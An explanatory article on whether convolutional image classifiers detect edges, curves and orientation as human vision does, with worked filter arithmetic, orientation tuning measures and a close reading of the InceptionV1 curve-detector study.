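# Do image classifiers detect the features people use? Edges, curves and orientation, and how to test for them

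## What it means for a network and a person to use the same features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "teapot", to a picture. The most closely studied classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. Researchers often find parts of these networks that respond to edges at particular angles, and sometimes parts that respond to curves. Cells in the visual areas of the brain respond to much the same things. Concluding from this similarity that the networks recognise objects as people do requires several further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

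In this field, a feature is any property of an image that a network or a brain could respond to, such as an edge at some angle, a curve, a patch of fur, or the outline of a whole animal.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel for brightness in greyscale, or three per pixel for red, green and blue in colour. The first layer of a convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small grids of learned numbers called weights. The network places each filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, likens this to matching a template. Among patches of equal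 overall strength, the sum is largest for the one with the same pattern as the filter. AlexNet, an influential early network of this kind, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights.

A unit, which many papers call a neuron, is one filter applied at every position. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image and position. Most networks replace negative sums with zero, so their activations are never negative.

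The second layer also has filters, but they slide over the first layer's activations instead of the pixels. A second-layer unit can therefore respond to a combination of edges, such as a corner, and units in later layers can respond to combinations of those. Each unit also depends on a larger patch of the picture, called its receptive field, than units in earlier layers do. If every filter measures 3 by 3 and moves one position at a time, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. Many networks also shrink the maps of activations between layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. The last layer turns the remaining activations into one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

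Before training, the weights are random numbers. For each training photograph, the network computes its scores, and a formula measures how far they are from the correct label. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of pictures. The procedure does not specify edges, curves or outlines, and the label "cat" does not mark which pixels make the picture one of a cat. If fur separates the cats from the teapots in the training set as well as outline does, the procedure does not particularly favor outline. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that the design of these networks lets them combine local features into whole shapes, but ordinary training does not automatically make them do so.

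### An edge filter worked by hand

Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has the weights (-1, 0, 1) in every row, and let 0 stand for a dark pixel and 1 for a bright one. On a vertical edge with the dark side on the left, every row of the patch is (0, 0, 1). Each row contributes (-1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows sum to 3. The same arithmetic gives the following sums for other patches.

| Patch | Its three rows | Sum |
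|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark to bright | (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Diagonal edge | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Horizontal edge | (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Uniform bright patch | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Vertical edge, bright to dark | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | -3, which becomes 0 |

The first three rows of the table give a rough tuning curve, a plot of a unit's activation against one property of the image. Here the property is the edge's orientation, and the activation falls from 3 to 2 to 0 as the edge turns from vertical to horizontal.

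The unit's activation depends on an edge's contrast as well as its orientation. A vertical edge whose bright side has a value of only two thirds gives a sum of 2, the same as the full-strength diagonal, so a single activation is not enough to determine an edge's orientation. Testing the effect of orientation requires holding the contrast fixed and varying the angle. The unit also responds to patterns that are not edges between a dark region and a bright one. A bright line one pixel wide gives 3 when it lies under the filter's right-hand column.

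### Edges, curves and shape in human vision

Recording from a single brain cell requires an electrode in the brain, so most of the evidence about such cells comes from cats and monkeys. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, studied 45 cells in detail in the area of the cat's cortex where visual signals first arrive, now usually called V1. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, but not to the same slit turned horizontal or to a large spot that covered its whole receptive field. They mapped the field with small spots and found that light in a central strip excited the cell, while light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit fell only on the strip, but a horizontal one also crossed the areas on either side, and the effects cancelled. Another cell had one excitatory area and one inhibitory area side by side,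 and it responded strongly to a boundary between light and dark if the boundary lay in exactly the right place. This resembles the filter above, which has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

The pattern held in monkeys, whose vision is closer to that of people. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) classified 177 of 272 macaque cells as complex, meaning that a line at the preferred angle evoked a response anywhere in the receptive field. The response weakened as the line turned away from that angle, and usually vanished well before 90 degrees. For most cells, they could specify the preferred angle to within 5 to 10 degrees.

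Curves become prominent in V4, an area between V1 and the regions that respond to whole objects such as faces. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, showed 366 closed shapes to two monkeys and recorded from 109 cells. No cell responded to just one overall shape. For most cells, the most effective shapes shared a particular piece of boundary at a particular place, such as a sharp corner at the lower left, and the rest of the shape mattered little. Descriptions based on curvature and position fitted the responses much better than descriptions based on edge orientation. The experimenters often passed over cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar, so the study establishes that cells responding to curvature at a particular position exist, but not how common they are. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* mentions earlier findings of curve-preferring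 cells in V1 and V2, although its own recordings showed organised clusters of them only in V4.

*Visual Functions of Primate Area V4* (Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim, 2020) describes a cell that responded strongly to a dent in the right side of a shape, but only weakly when the identical contour formed a bulge on the left of another shape. A detector for a piece of curve would have responded equally to both. This cell's response also depended on where the contour sat on the object and on which side of the contour the object lay. That property matters when comparing these cells with units in a network.

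None of this shows which features people use to recognise things. That takes studies of behaviour, such as the well-known experiments on how children learn words. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed children an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name such as "dax", and asked which other objects had the same name. By about the age of two, children chose objects of the same shape over objects of the same material or size. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias, and researchers later borrowed the name for a score they compute for networks. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review 30 years of such experiments and find that the effect is robust but depends on circumstances. A child's vocabulary predicts it better than age does. When an object has eyes or other signs of being an animal, three-year-olds look for a match in texture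 as well as shape before they extend its name. Around their first birthday, children recognise things largely by parts, such as a cat's whiskers or a car's wheels, and they learn to use the overall shape closer to the age of two. Vision researchers similarly distinguish local shape, the contours of small parts, from global shape, the arrangement of those parts into a whole outline.

The dax experiment measures something narrower than object recognition. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the standard version uses very simple objects and that the correct choice is an exact copy of the target's shape. To choose correctly, a child needs to know that names go with shape, but does not need to analyse a shape into parts. Pasupathy and colleagues cite separate work to support their view that shape is the fastest and most important cue for recognising familiar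 objects, though they grant that people can also use colour and texture.

Line drawings offer a more direct test, because they leave out colour and most surface detail. According to *Where to draw the line?*, people recognise line drawings of real-world scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs, and even chimpanzees understand them without training. But in *Drawings of THINGS*, which covers 1,854 kinds of object, people recognised 26.5% of drawings by non-experts and 52.65% of photographs. Poor drawing could explain some of that gap, though it is less likely to explain why Spanish-speaking children named photographs more accurately than matched line drawings in *Examining the influence of picture format on children's naming responses*. Contours therefore give people much of the information they need to recognise things, and surface detail still helps.

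Researchers disagree about why line drawings work. One proposal is that a drawn line activates the brain's edge-sensitive cells, much as the thin bright line activated the filter above. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, argues instead that the visual system treats a drawing as an approximately realistic picture of a solid scene with a particular kind of material and lighting. *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021) develops this argument, suggesting that edges may be good places to put lines even if they don't explain how people perceive the drawing. So even for human vision, the discovery of edge-sensitive cells has not settled what edges contribute to recognition.

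### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that a network "uses edges like people do" contains three claims. The first, detection, is that something inside the network responds when the feature is present and not when it is absent. The second, reliance, is that the network's answers depend on the feature, so accuracy falls when information about it is removed. The third, human-like reliance, is that the network depends on the feature to a similar degree and in similar arrangements as human recognition does, and fails in similar ways when the feature is missing or misleading.

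A toy version of reading handwritten digits shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. It uses three figures: a 7, a 1, and a 1 with a foot. Each is drawn in bright squares (marked X) on a dark background, with a dark margin on every side.

```
   7        1      1 with a foot

 XXXXX    ..X..    ..X..
 ....X    ..X..    ..X..
 ....X    ..X..    ..X..
 ....X    ..X..    ..X..
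 ....X    ..X..    XXXXX
```

A network can detect a feature without relying on it. Turned on its side, the edge filter has the rows (-1, -1, -1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A unit with this filter detects the bar of the 7, where its activation reaches 3, while on the plain 1 it never exceeds 1. Suppose the network's last layer gives this unit a weight of zero, counts the bright squares, and labels the image a 7 when there are more than seven. The 7 has nine and the 1 has five, so the network labels both correctly. Switching off the bar unit changes neither label.

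Suppose a second network outputs "7" whenever the bar unit's activation exceeds 1.5 anywhere in the picture. Without the unit, this network would classify everything as a 1, so it does rely on the bar. But when it is shown the 1 with a foot, the unit's activation reaches 2 at the foot, and the network outputs "7". A person reads a 1, because the bar of a 7 belongs at the top of the stem. The network uses the same feature as the person, but regardless of where it is in the figure.

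The network that counts squares also classifies the footed 1 as a 7, because that figure has nine bright squares too. The two networks therefore agree on all three pictures, including their mistakes, even though they use different features. They would disagree on a 7 drawn at 70% brightness. Its total brightness is only 6.3, so the first network outputs "1", but the bar unit still reaches 2.1, so the second network outputs "7". Much of the skill in testing real classifiers is in finding pictures like this one.

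An edge in a photograph can belong to an object's outline or to its texture, meaning a repeated fine pattern on a surface, such as fur or woven cloth. John Tsotsos, a vision scientist at York University in Toronto, described texture to Quanta Magazine as groups of line segments that line up in the same way. A unit that responds to short vertical edges will respond to both the side of a cup and upright blades of grass, and later layers can use its activations to detect either. A network with many edge detectors can therefore still label a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant, as several networks did in an experiment described in the same article.

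The absence of an obvious detector also proves little, because a network can spread information about a feature over many units, none of which responds to it cleanly. The table lists the kinds of test relevant to each claim.

| Claim | What has to be shown | Kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Activations follow the feature while other properties of the image vary | Inspecting filters; measuring tuning curves with images drawn for the purpose; searching for combinations of units that carry the feature |
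| Reliance | Accuracy or answers change when the feature is unavailable or conflicts with another | Switching units off; retraining on altered images; removing one kind of information from the image; setting two features against each other in one image |
| Human-like reliance | People and the network respond alike to the same changes | Giving people and networks the same altered images; comparing which images they get wrong and which regions of an image matter to each |

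## Checking the first layer for edges and orientation

The first layer is the easiest part of a network to inspect, because its weights apply directly to pixels. Plotting software can draw each filter as a tiny picture, with large weights bright and small ones dark. For colour images, the filter's three grids of weights become the red, green and blue of the picture. An edge filter looks like a light stripe next to a dark one. This method stops working at the second layer, because each weight there multiplies the activation of another unit and so doesn't correspond to a brightness or colour.

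Plots of first-layer filters usually stretch the contrast of each filter separately to make its pattern visible, so a filter whose weights are all close to zero can look as crisp as one that strongly affects the network. People may also disagree about whether a blurry 5 by 5 pattern is an edge. To make the inspection more exact, researchers can fit a mathematical function to the weights and measure how the unit's activation changes with the angle of a test pattern.

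### Fitting a Gabor function

A Gabor function describes a patch of stripes that fades towards its borders. Vision scientists use it as a model of the orientation-selective cells in V1. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, write it as

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos ω + y sin ω and y′ = −x sin ω + y cos ω. Here x and y give a position relative to the centre of the filter, and x′ and y′ give the same position on axes turned by the angle ω. The cosine produces the stripes and the exponential makes them fade.

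| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| ω | Orientation: the direction across the stripes, which themselves run at right angles to it |
| λ | Wavelength: the distance from one bright stripe to the next |
| ψ | Phase: 0 puts a bright stripe in the middle of the filter, and 90 or −90 degrees puts a boundary there |
| σ | Size: how far from the centre the pattern extends before it fades |
| γ | Elongation: values below 1 stretch the patch along its stripes |

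The edge filter from the previous section, with (-1, 0, 1) in every row, is a special case of the formula. When ω is 0, λ is 4 pixels, ψ is −90 degrees and σ is so large that nothing fades, the formula reduces to sin(πx/2), which equals −1, 0 and 1 at the three columns. Changing ψ to 0 gives (0, 1, 0) in every row, a filter for a thin vertical line.

A fitting program searches for the five parameters and overall strength that bring the Gabor closest to the learned weights, then calculates how much of the variation in the weights the fit accounts for. A 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights, so six adjustable numbers will fit it fairly well whatever the network has learned. A good fit is much more informative for AlexNet's filters, which have 121 weights per colour. Love and colleagues also point out that several of the parameters are hard to interpret in filters as small as those most networks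 use.

### Measuring a tuning curve

The second measurement uses the unit's activations instead of its weights. A program draws a grating, a set of parallel light and dark stripes, at many angles between 0 and 180 degrees, keeping the contrast and stripe width the same. At each angle the experimenter records the highest activation anywhere in the image, because an edge filter responds only where a boundary falls in the right place. Some units respond only to fine stripes and others only to broad ones, so the experimenter repeats the series with several widths and keeps the width that gives the strongest response. Plotting activation against angle gives the tuning curve.

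An orientation selectivity index condenses the curve into one number:

index = |Σ R(θ)e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

R(θ) is the activation at angle θ, and e^(2iθ) is an arrow of length 1 pointing at twice that angle. Each activation scales the length of its arrow, and the scaled arrows are then laid end to end. The index is the straight-line distance from the start of the first arrow to the tip of the last, divided by the sum of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for a unit that responds at only one angle and 0 for a unit that responds equally at every angle.

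Suppose a unit's activations are 10, 4, 0 and 4 at four angles.

| Angle of grating | Activation | Direction of arrow | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0° | 10 |
| 45° | 4 | 90° | 4i |
| 90° | 0 | 180° | 0 |
| 135° | 4 | 270° | −4i |

The contributions at 45 and 135 degrees cancel, which leaves an arrow of length 10. The activations add up to 18, so the index is 10/18, or 0.56. The preferred orientation is half the angle of the final arrow, which here is 0 degrees.

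The angle is doubled because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. Doubling also makes perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions, so they cancel. Without doubling, the arrows in this example would add up to one pointing at about 30 degrees, even though the unit responds most at 0 degrees and equally on either side.

The index doesn't distinguish a unit that responds to both arms of a cross, with activations of 10, 0, 10 and 0, from a unit with no preference. Both score 0, although their tuning curves differ. The index also depends on the learned constant that most networks add to each sum before they replace negative values with zero. Without a constant, the 3 by 3 edge filter gives 3, 2, 0 and 2 for the edges in the earlier example (the second diagonal matches the first), so its index is 3/7, or 0.43. With the same weights and a constant of −2, the activations would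 be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the index would be 1.

### Networks trained on photographs

AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs in 1,000 categories. As Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) recount in *Unveiling the Unseen*, its designers reported in 2012 that filters in the early layers detect edges, or edges of particular colours, and the filters' resemblance to Gabor functions became one of the best-known links between machine learning and neuroscience.

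Chris Olah and colleagues later sorted the early units of InceptionV1, another ImageNet network, by hand. Its first layer contains 28 Gabor-like filters, along with units for colour contrast and some that fit neither group. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for a way to find the same properties automatically. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations of the whole layer at one random position in each. Independent component analysis, a statistical technique for separating mixed signals, reduced these records to 16 components. For each component, they generated a series of images running from its lowest to its highest value and looked at what changed. The components included the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and four colour contrasts: green with purple, orange with blue,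 green with red, and blue with red.

Dey and colleagues also tried several techniques on 28 artificial Gabor filters whose properties they knew. Independent component analysis recovered frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis, a more common technique, missed angle, and two others recovered none of the three. A researcher using the wrong technique could therefore conclude that orientation did not matter in a layer made entirely of oriented filters. The InceptionV1 result is less certain than the result on artificial filters, because the properties to look for came from Olah's sorting and a person had to decide what each series of images showed. Dey and colleagues themselves warn of confirmation bias.

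Filters beyond the first layer are usually harder to read. A layer with 64 inputs and 128 outputs has a separate grid of weights for each pairing of input and output, or 8,192 grids. Many newer networks use depthwise filters instead. These have one grid for each of the 64 inputs, and a 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the 64 results into 128 outputs. Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million depthwise filters in each of two sizes from trained networks. They trained a small network to compress each filter into one number and reconstruct it from that number, then labelled the recurring patterns by eye.

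In ConvNeXtV2, the network studied most closely, the most common pattern was a bright centre with a darker surround, or the reverse. Crosses came next, followed by edge filters with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. These patterns appeared at every depth, but crosses became more common in later layers and dominated the last one. The analysis left out the first layer, which was already known to learn Gabor-like filters.

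The method classified 97% of the filters in the small version of ConvNeXtV2, 95% in its predecessor ConvNeXt, and 57% in a network called ConvMixer. The criterion was fairly loose, because a 7 by 7 filter needed a correlation of only 0.7 with the nearest redrawn pattern, so the pattern might account for only about half of the variation in the filter's weights. A round centre-surround filter responds about equally to edges at every angle, so its orientation selectivity index is close to 0. The most common filters in these networks therefore resemble the standard model of retinal cells more than they resemble the oriented cells of V1.

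Replacing the filters gives stronger evidence that the patterns matter. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of patterns that could replace all 6,624 depthwise filters in the small ConvNeXtV2. They found eight: four that compare neighbouring pixels, a horizontal and a vertical edge filter, a centre-surround filter and a slight blur. When they replaced each learned filter with the closest of the eight, scaled and shifted to fit, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.7% without retraining. When they trained the network from scratch with the eight patterns fixed, it reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary version. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that idealised mathematical versions of such filters work almost as well as the learned ones.

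### Handwritten digits

Introductions to neural networks often describe digit recognition in stages, with early units detecting edges, later ones joining the edges into strokes and loops, and the last ones joining these into digits. Grant Sanderson presented this idea in 2017 on his YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, then showed that his example network did not work that way. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units each and classifies about 96% of new digits correctly, but pictures of its first-layer weights look almost random.

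The design of that network makes the result less surprising. It is fully connected, so each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel and does not slide across the image. A unit that detects an edge at the top of the image cannot detect the same edge at the bottom, and 16 units are far too few to cover every angle at every position.

The filters that a convolutional network learns can be hard to interpret. Love and colleagues trained a network with 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. It reached about 99% accuracy after one pass through the training images. Some of its filters seemed to detect edges, but others had irregular patterns, and it was hard to tell how they contributed to the network's answer. Love and colleagues argue that more training would probably not change the filters much, since so few errors remained to correct. They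 also propose a first layer with fixed edge and line filters, which gives them a reason to stress how untidy the learned ones are.

Rafegas and Vanrell (2015), in *Understanding learned CNN features through Filter Decoding with Substitution*, found a sequence much closer to the textbook one. They studied LeNet, an early design for reading digits, also trained on MNIST. To see what a deeper filter responds to, they replaced each of its weights with a picture of the earlier filter it applies to, scaled by the weight, and added the overlapping pictures. They enlarged the pictures wherever the network had shrunk its activation maps. Most of the 20 first-layer filters were oriented edges. The decoded pictures showed bars, corners, line endings and crossings for the 50 filters in the next convolutional layer, and whole digits for later filters.

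The decoding treats the network as if it only multiplied and added. This is nearly true of this version of LeNet, which replaces negative values with zero at only one point, but the steps that shrink the maps break the assumption. The mean squared error between the decoded filters' responses and the real ones rose from about 0.002 in the second convolutional layer to 0.012 in the third and 0.078 in the last. Caution is also needed because digits consist of strokes, so almost any pattern that correlates with digits will look somewhat like a stroke.

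A decoded picture shows which pattern would strongly activate a unit, but a stroke detector must also not respond when the stroke is absent. Testing this would require recording each unit's tuning curve for strokes of one thickness, drawn at many angles, lengths and curvatures. It would also require testing near misses, such as two separate dots where the ends of the stroke would be.

The two papers describe their first-layer filters differently, even though the filters are the same size and were trained on the same digits. Both descriptions are based on inspecting the filters by eye. Gabor fits and tuning curves would show whether the networks differ or only the descriptions do.

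### Comparing with random filters and other training data

A measurement on a trained network means little without the same measurement on an untrained one. Consider a filter with these weights, which have no obvious pattern:

```
 -1   2   1
  2  -2   1
 -2   1   0
```

For the same four edges as before, its activations are 2, 0, 0 and 1. Its orientation selectivity index is √5/3, or 0.75, well above the proper edge filter's 0.43. Small random filters often prefer some angle by chance, especially when the test uses only a few angles. Running the Gabor fits and the gratings on the network before training as well gives a baseline, and only the difference from that baseline counts as learned.

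A further control tests whether a network needs to learn its filters. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained standard networks while keeping every filter larger than 1 by 1 at its random starting values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, four networks lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 points and the other networks lost between 3 and 8.

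The networks that coped well did so because they have a 1 by 1 convolution after each layer of random filters, which can add and subtract the filters' outputs. Take one random filter with (2, 5, 1) in every row and another with (3, 5, 0). Neither is an edge filter, but the first minus the second is (-1, 0, 1), the edge filter worked through above. Nine random 3 by 3 filters are almost always enough to build any 3 by 3 filter this way. In practice, other operations between the two steps interfere with this, so Gavrikov and Keuper also built a version without them. With 128 times as many random filters as the original layers had, this version reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs.

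A network can therefore classify images accurately without visible edge filters in its first layer. But a plot of first-layer filters that look like noise does not rule out edge detection, because the next step may combine those filters into edge filters.

The eight-filter paper includes a random control that seems to support the opposite conclusion. When Babaiee and colleagues replaced the filters of a trained ConvNeXtV2 with the closest matches from eight random patterns, accuracy dropped to about 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. But the rest of the network had already learned to work with the original filters and had no chance to adjust. Ten patterns sampled evenly from the range of real trained filters did almost as badly in the small ConvNeXtV2, at 1.0%. The drop shows how precisely the parts of a trained network are adapted to each other. Gavrikov and Keuper's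 experiment is a better test of whether a network could learn to do without filters like the original ones.

Training networks on specialised images shows how much their filters depend on the training data. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) trained a network on about 55,000 images of galaxies. Its first layer contained filters for colours, textures and edges, much like those of networks trained on everyday photographs, but the edge filters seemed to favour curved edges. A preference for curves makes sense for images of round objects, though it was also judged by eye. In *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020), a network learned to match pictures of the iris. Its smallest filters became edge detectors, its medium ones became blob detectors, and only the largest kept some properties of a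 Gabor. This happened even when training started from Gabor filters.

The training task matters too. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet that learned from colour photographs without human labels, and most of its first-layer filters picked up only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the researchers passed the photographs through a Sobel filter before training, but that filter brings out edges, so the edges were largely in the input already.

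### Why edge filters say little about recognition

Edges are among the most common patterns in small patches of photographs. Earlier work that Love and colleagues build on found that high-contrast patches of natural images cluster around edges and lines, and that the weights of trained networks often converge to the same patterns. A network could therefore learn edge filters because they describe images efficiently, regardless of how it later uses them.

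On ImageNet, the networks with eight fixed patterns matched networks that learned thousands of filters. With the same eight patterns, a small ConvNeXt trained only on a set of flower photographs reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% when it learned its own filters. On breeds of cats and dogs, it reached 66.4%, compared with 36.3%. Two of these networks could have identical filters while one identified orchids and the other terriers. If one relied on the outline of a petal and the other on the texture of a coat, the difference would have to come from the weights that combine the filters' outputs, which a plot of the filters doesn't show.

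## Testing whether a unit deeper in the network detects curves

Plots of weights stop being readable beyond the first layer, so researchers mostly have to work out what a unit responds to from its activations. One of the most thorough studies of this kind concerns ten units in InceptionV1 that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call curve detectors in *Zoom In*. They are in layer mixed3b and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different angle. The team expected to need a week to understand them but spent months. Many of the experiments used only unit 379, usually written 3b:379.

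Researchers widely accept that networks have edge detectors, but many doubt that they have detectors for ears or cars. Curves are a useful test case because they fall between the two. They are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can control every property of the stimulus.

The team distinguished four claims that people might make when they say a unit detects curves. Causality means the curve itself activates the unit, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. Generality means the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means the unit has no meaningful second function. Family means the units together cover curves at every angle.

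### Generating an image that activates the unit

Feature visualisation produces an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise and calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. This is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

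For the 3 by 3 edge filter with (-1, 0, 1) in every row, the calculation is simple because brightening a pixel changes the sum in proportion to that pixel's weight. The program would darken the left column, brighten the right one and leave the middle one as noise. In a deeper unit, the effect of one pixel depends on the rest of the image, so the program has to recalculate after every step. By itself, this method often produces fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly as the program runs, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements build up.

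For the curve units, this procedure produced curves every time. The team also added a term that rewards a set of images for differing from one another, which can reveal a second kind of pattern if the unit responds to one, but the images were still curves. For 4e:55, a unit in a later layer, the same technique produces images of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

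Less expectedly, the two sides of a generated curve tend to have opposite colours, and short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. The team called these lines "combing" and found them in several networks. They may appear because curves in photographs often have such lines, as on the rim of a clock or a wheel with spokes, or they may be a side effect of a shortcut in how the network builds its curve detectors.

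Olah and colleagues argue that these images establish a causal link, because the program added everything in them to raise the unit's activation. This is true of the generated images, but the unit may respond to something different in photographs.

### Sampling photographs at every level of activation

The usual shortcut is to collect the photographs that activate a unit most. For 3b:379, many of these show clocks, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that the unit detects clocks. They could also miss a second function that produces weaker activations.

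The team therefore looked at the whole range. It used the sum that the unit computes before negative values become zero, which separates images that merely fail to activate the unit from images that push it far below zero. For 3b:379 this sum averages about -200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Among the positive cases, high values are exponentially rarer than low ones. Random samples from different parts of the range looked like this:

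| Sum for 3b:379 | What the images typically contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the generated image, at the same angle |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves, for example too flat or at a slightly different angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred angle |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away |

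A curve detector's activation should fall gradually from good curves to poor ones, as it does here. The last row also shows that a curve facing the wrong way pushes the sum much lower than a blank wall does, though both leave the unit's activation at zero.

### Finding which part of the image is responsible

An activation is a single number for everything inside the receptive field, so it doesn't show whether a clock's rim or its hands produced it. Attribution divides that number among the units in the previous layer. Each unit's contribution is its activation times the weight connecting it to 3b:379, and the contributions plus a constant add up to the input to 3b:379's activation function.

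Suppose the image is a clock, with invented numbers and the constant left out. Units that respond to pieces of curve along the rim contribute 320, those that respond to the straight hands contribute 30, and those that respond to curves facing the other way contribute -50. The sum is 300, and nearly all of the positive part comes from the rim. A list of contributions is hard to interpret, so the team turned them into pictures by running feature visualisation on the previous layer's units, each weighted by its contribution. In the photographs that activated 3b:379 strongly, these pictures traced the curves.

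This kind of attribution goes back only one layer, so it is only as informative as what is already known about the units in that layer. It is also slightly inexact. Olah and colleagues note that the curve units receive their input through an intermediate 1 by 1 convolution. Treating the two steps as one set of weights ignores that negative values are set to zero between them.

### Labelling images without seeing the activations

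Someone who knows that a photograph activated a curve detector will probably find a curve in it. To avoid this bias, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images without seeing their activations. The team drew a fixed number of images at random from each band of 100 on the activation scale, because a plain random sample would have been mostly images that don't activate the unit.

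He used four labels. A "curve" had to run across most of the image at roughly the angle in the feature visualisation. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as a sharp angle interrupting it. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle, and everything else was "unrelated".

The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation, and strong activations almost always went with curves. But many weakly activating images had no curve that Cammarata could see. And because strong activations are so rare, most of the curves in the dataset seemed to be in images where the unit was silent or barely active. An invented set of 1,000 image patches, 11% of them active, shows how both can happen in a unit that responds well to curves:

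| Patches | Activation of each | Patches labelled as curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 10 | 600 | 9 | 6,000 | 5,400 |

Fifty of the 59 curves here are in patches that produce little or no activation. Only 29 of the 110 patches that activate the unit at all, or 26%, contain a curve. Judged by these frequencies, the unit is a poor curve detector.

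The team preferred a measure called contribution to expected value. The expected value is the average activation over all patches, which in the example is 10,000 / 1,000 = 10. The contribution of curves is their share of the total activation, which in the example is 6,200 / 10,000, or 62%. For the real 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55%.

The measure weights by activation because later layers do the same. An activation of 600 has 15 times the effect of an activation of 40 on a unit in the next layer, and an activation of zero has none. Where the network keeps only the largest value in a block, strong activations matter even more. The measure leaves out the weights in later layers, so it describes how much of the unit's output comes from curves, but not how much those curves affect the label.

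The remaining 45% of the unit's expected value comes from images with no visible curve. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Attribution pictures gave some support for labelling errors, because they led the team to find faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. The team suggested that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person.

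The unit may well detect faint curves that the labeller missed, but using attribution pictures to resolve disagreements favours the unit. If a faint curve in the picture is enough to reject a label, the labels can hardly count as evidence against the unit. The method that produces the pictures was also built to show what the unit responds to. There was only one labeller, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree, and that labeller had helped design the study and knew which shape to look for. Having several outsiders label the same images, including the faint ones, would be a fairly cheap way to find out how much of the 45% is really error.

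### Rotating photographs and drawing curves

The sampled photographs suggest that each unit prefers curves at a particular angle. To test this, the team took photographs that strongly activate one of the ten units, rotated them in small steps and recorded all ten activations. Plotted against angle, each unit's activation had a single peak around its preferred angle. As a photograph turned away from one unit's preferred angle, that unit's activation fell and another's rose.

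The orientation selectivity index used for gratings has to be changed for curves. An arch turned by 180 degrees becomes a cup, whereas a straight line looks the same. The test therefore has to rotate curves through a full 360 degrees, and the index should not double their angles. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for an arch, 2 for a cup and 0 for the two sideways curves. With doubled angles, the index is 12/12, or 1, and the unit seems perfectly selective. Without doubling, it is (10 - 2)/12, or 0.67. The team found weak second responses like this, which it called echoes, in curve units in the two layers before mixed3b, but not in mixed3b itself.

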